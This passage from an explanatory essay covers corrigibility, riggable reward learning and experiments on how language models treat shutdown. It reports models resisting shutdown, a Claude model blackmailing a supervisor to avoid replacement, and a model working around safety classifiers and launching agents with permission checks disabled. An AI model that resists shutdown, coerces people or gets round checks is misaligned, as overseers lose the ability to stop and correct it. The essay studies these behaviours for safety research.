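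- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask.

A learned goal comes closest to being a fixed state when the learning process is uninfluenceable. An environment specifies what the agent would observe after anything it might do, so it works like a dependency hypothesis. The agent's policy doesn't affect which environment it is in, so if the correct goal depends only on the environment, the agent can affect how much it finds out about the goal but not what the goal is.

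Suppose there is an even chance that the developers always intended the new goal, and they will retrain the agent if and only if they did. Accepting the retraining offer then scores 10 by the intended goal in either case. Refusing scores 9 if they intended the old goal and 3 if they intended the new one, for an average of 6, so the agent accepts. It would also gain nothing by tricking its overseers into installing an easier goal, because outcomes would still be judged by the intended goal.

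Unriggability is weaker protection. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal still has probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

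Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove that every unriggable process can be matched, over a large enough set of environments, with an uninfluenceable process that has the same expected reward function after each complete history and so leads to the same optimal behavior. The matching process can have strange goals. For the child whose parents answer independently, one such process gives a goal of 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's when both parents would say "banker".

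They also prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never "sacrifices reward with certainty", which means choosing a policy when another is sure to do better by every reward function the agent might learn. A process is riggable exactly when some relabeling of its reward functions would make the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker", the father is certain to say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 whichever goal it adopts. The child still asks her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor.

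This is like paying to protect the windshield, except that an intact windshield is a real benefit. If the child was trying to find out what it should do, being given an easier goal doesn't help it.

In simulations, Armstrong and colleagues placed the child in a small grid with the parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each move lost it 0.1, and a child that asked nobody remained evenly divided between the goals. They compared this standard learner with a "counterfactual" one, whose goal was whatever it would have learned by going straight to the mother. They took the mother's answer as correct and trained each learner 1,000 times. The table gives the values of the optimal policies:

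| Parents' answers | Standard learner, by its own estimate | Standard learner, by the correct goal | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids asking and takes the money. When they answer independently, it asks the father because he is closer.

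The counterfactual method, which resembles the remedy for the wristband robot, can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, developers can tell an agent to maximize whatever reward function someone would have written down if the developers had never switched the agent on. The agent then gains nothing by writing a reward function itself.

The method also shares that remedy's drawback as a way of controlling an agent. Developers often retrain an agent because of something they could learn only by watching it run. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, developers have to settle in advance what would count as the right goal, including what "asking" and "parent" mean. Hudson's goals that accept updates let developers change their minds later, and rely on the agent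 having nothing to gain by refusing.

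## What trained language models do when their choices affect oversight

Developers don't build language models to follow a particular decision theory, so only experiments can show how these models treat their own oversight. The most direct experiment would hold the payoffs constant and vary only how much an act changes the chance of shutdown or retraining. If a model's choices varied with the size of that change, the model would not be treating its oversight as fixed.

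In the paperclip example, an experimenter can hold the probability of early shutdown at 0.9 under Allow and vary its probability under Resist, r. Allow is then worth 1.2 paperclips and Resist is worth 2(1 − r). As r is lowered from 0.9 to 0.1, an agent that maximizes expected paperclips switches to Resist once r falls below 0.4. An agent that treats the verdict as fixed picks Allow throughout, but so do a neutral agent, an obedient agent and one that doesn't understand the numbers. Resistance is easier to interpret, because a model that disables its off switch to finish a task is using its influence over the verdict and so can't be treating the verdict as fixed.

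### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiment is by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen leading models math problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a warning that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

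The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

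These conditions varied the instructions but kept the model's power over its shutdown the same. The results still answer part of the question, because a model that expected to be shut down whatever it did would have had no reason to interfere with the script.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tried to find out why this happens. They built a similar environment at Google DeepMind and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately. Looking through the files first counted as a failure.

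| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and the model should allow it by asking for the next problem | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown also means wiping the model and replacing it with a newer one | 100% |
| No conflict: the request comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

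OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes of each of the last three versions. A perfect record doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that fails in 0.3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without failing.

When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning mentioned finishing the problems or saving its progress. In 89% of these episodes, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the behavior better than a survival drive does, though they don't rule out a mild preference for survival. They also tested Palisade's clarified prompts, which were less effective than their own.

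A reader of the post objected that the results fit better with another explanation, in which the model recognizes that avoiding shutdown would help with its task but gives more weight to an explicit instruction. The DeepMind side replied that a goal the model takes from its prompt is much less worrying than one it carries between contexts, since a user can override a prompted goal in plain language. This distinction matters a great deal for safety, but much less for whether the model treats its shutdown as fixed. On either account, the model acts as though it could prevent shutdown, and the instructions affect whether it tries.

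### How far the evidence reaches

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Schlatter and colleagues' results that future systems will resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm. The results come from a single task in a single study. Most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified came from one model, Grok 4, which researchers already considered unusually risky. Finally, Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated the resistance in the models they tested by clarifying the instructions further.

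The first two are good reasons to doubt a forecast of catastrophe. They are weaker against the narrower claim that some models use their influence over shutdown, because one task is enough to support that claim. The third is fair only for the conditions with added instructions, since without them all three of the most capable models usually resisted. Thorstad also counts the "wiped and replaced" version as evidence that giving models a reason for shutdown helps. But compliance was already 100% before Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that detail, and they added it to make resistance more tempting.

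In another experiment that Thorstad discusses, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Lonely CDT would remove this kind of influence from an agent's planning, because the threat works only by changing another agent's decision. Most models in the study still blackmailed the supervisor when they had no explicit goal and the replacement system shared the company's priorities. The experimenters couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, how much from bad reasoning about the company's interests and how much from suspicion of the setup.

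### Requests to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) address the complaint about relying on a single task. They take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off at some point, insert a request to stop and observe how a model responds. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check that the request carries a trusted operator's signature. The requests take six forms, including a plain order to stop, an emergency elsewhere in the company and a warning that the agent has nearly used up its computing budget.

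The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on 50 real sessions between developers and coding agents from the SWE-chat collection. Each model received six requests at each of ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. They also ran a smaller set of benchmark tests without the signature check. The table gives the percentage of responses that failed to comply.

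| | SWE-bench, check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
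| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |

An agent that treats a request as evidence of what its overseer wants should comply more readily when it can confirm who sent it. Models complied more often when they could check the sender in 12 of the 14 comparisons, which fits the off-switch game. But the check came with a reminder in each request and instructions that listed stopping as an option, so it may have only made requests harder to overlook. In 77% of the non-compliant responses without the check, the model carried on with the task.

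Doubt about the sender can't fully explain the non-compliance either, because 61% of the non-compliant responses in SWE-chat came after the system had confirmed the signature. Some models wrote that the task took priority or that they had nearly finished it. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, as one would expect if being close to finishing made models less likely to comply. Terminal-Bench showed no such rise.

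A few responses treated shutdown as something that would happen anyway. After receiving a budget warning with an order to stop, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This resembles Backup, where the agent takes shutdown as given and works around it. A model can therefore disobey an order to stop without trying to prevent shutdown.

A model that is willing to stop can also obey unauthorized shutdown requests. Biyani and colleagues hid such requests in files and query results that the models read, again without the signature check. Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 requests, Grok for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

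Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their method tests whether agents comply with a request once it arrives, not whether they try to prevent the request. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would get a perfect score. The tests also cover only goals that the model received in its prompt.

Some evidence about prevention comes from ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers in rare cases, and in very rare cases launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

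Researchers have seen some models take their own possible retraining into account when answering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a related behavior in which the models reason about how a grader will score their work.

### Newcomb-like problems

The shutdown experiments can't show whether a model reasons causally or evidentially, because both kinds of agent would jam an off switch. Newcomb-like problems, such as the choice between Comply and Grab, can distinguish between the two.

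In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about such problems. Some test understanding, such as by asking what CDT would recommend. Others ask what the model itself would do when CDT and EDT disagree. Models that understood the theories better tended to favor EDT. According to the research organization Epoch AI, DTBench, a benchmark that Oesterheld largely wrote, has 407 questions that test understanding and 130 that ask what the model would do.

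In June 2026, Anthropic reported the same pattern in recent Claude models, and found that agreement with EDT also rises when a model uses more computation to answer. But EDT and functional decision theory (FDT) give the same answer to many of the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 responses in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a similar theory would recommend. In 90, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it followed their shared recommendation every time. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not with EDT, and it followed FDT in 10.

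But FDT doesn't explain every departure from EDT. Emery Cooper, who validated the DTBench questions, examined the answers of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. Excluding questions with confounding factors, Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT on 17 questions. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT recommend the same thing on 13 of these. One of the confounded questions, which appears in the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new agent will learn to behave more like a causal theorist. Opus 4.7 answered "no" every time. The scoring counts this as the CDT answer, but an evidential theorist could easily give it too.

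A model's stated answers can also reflect what it has read. In one of Anthropic's examples, paying a blackmailer $100 million would be evidence that a scandal costing $150 million had not happened. An EDT agent pays, while CDT and FDT agents refuse. Mythos 5 refused, but it had recognized the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and noted the expected answer. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal poll, likewise suggests that models may have picked up their views from people who write about decision theory online.

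Training could also push behavior away from these stated views. Anthropic cites an argument by Mallen (2026) that reinforcement learning may favor CDT, because many algorithms select acts that cause high reward. The value-learning agents that Bell and colleagues studied behave as CDT recommends when a predictor reads their policy. A model might therefore recommend taking one box when asked for its opinion, yet grab computing power when it has learned that doing so brings high reward.

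### Choices in a game

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, come closer to measuring choices. They had nine models play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, while keeping the payoffs the same. An evidential agent should start cooperating once similarity is high enough, while a causal agent should always defect.

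Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 fitted neither theory, since it cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at higher levels.

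In their reasoning, the models that cooperated often treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and used it to work out which act was better for themselves, which looks like EDT. But Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when Kundu and colleagues told them only that a score existed and was unavailable, and in other tests Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. So the models may have been reacting to the mention of similarity as much as to the strength of the evidence. They also had nothing at stake beyond the points in the prompt, and each result comes from ten samples.

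### What the behavior fits, and the missing experiment

No single framework fits all of this behavior. The models that sabotaged a shutdown script did not treat the verdict as fixed, and they were not neutral about it either, unless the sabotage set back nothing they cared about. Most of the results fit an agent that knows it can affect its shutdown and weighs its task against its instructions, usually following the instructions when they are clear. This is close to Thorstad's point that a request can change what an agent prefers. But the models did not all give requests the absolute priority that Benavoli and colleagues would, because some carried on after confirming that the request was genuine. Hudson and Thornley's group trained or prompted agents to accept shutdown, or to choose run lengths at random, so those agents show what designers can produce but are not evidence of what ordinary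 training produces.

None of these studies varied only the chance of shutdown. Kundu and colleagues' design could be adapted to do so, with r in place of the similarity score. Biyani and colleagues suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, so that a model would have to act on it and not just say what it would do. Comparing different ways of producing the same change in probability would then help distinguish the frameworks. In the table, "switches" means the agent gives up a paperclip to avoid an early end once r is below 0.4.

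| | Jamming the button | Persuading the overseer | Preventing a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected paperclips | switches | switches | switches |
| Lonely CDT | switches | never | switches |
| Neutral, with shutdown defined as receiving a signal | never | never | switches |
| Obeys an instruction to allow shutdown | never | never | switches |

Removing the instruction would separate the last two rows, because the obedient agent, unlike the neutral one, would start to resist. The neutral agent would still make the same choices as an agent that believed it had no influence over its overseers, so the experimenter would also have to ask the model how long it expected to run after each act. To study retraining, the experimenter could replace early shutdown with a change of goal and keep the same probabilities. To test for evidential reasoning, the experimenter could offer Comply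 and Grab, vary the accuracy of the overseers' test, and check whether the model switches to Comply when the accuracy rises above 0.75.
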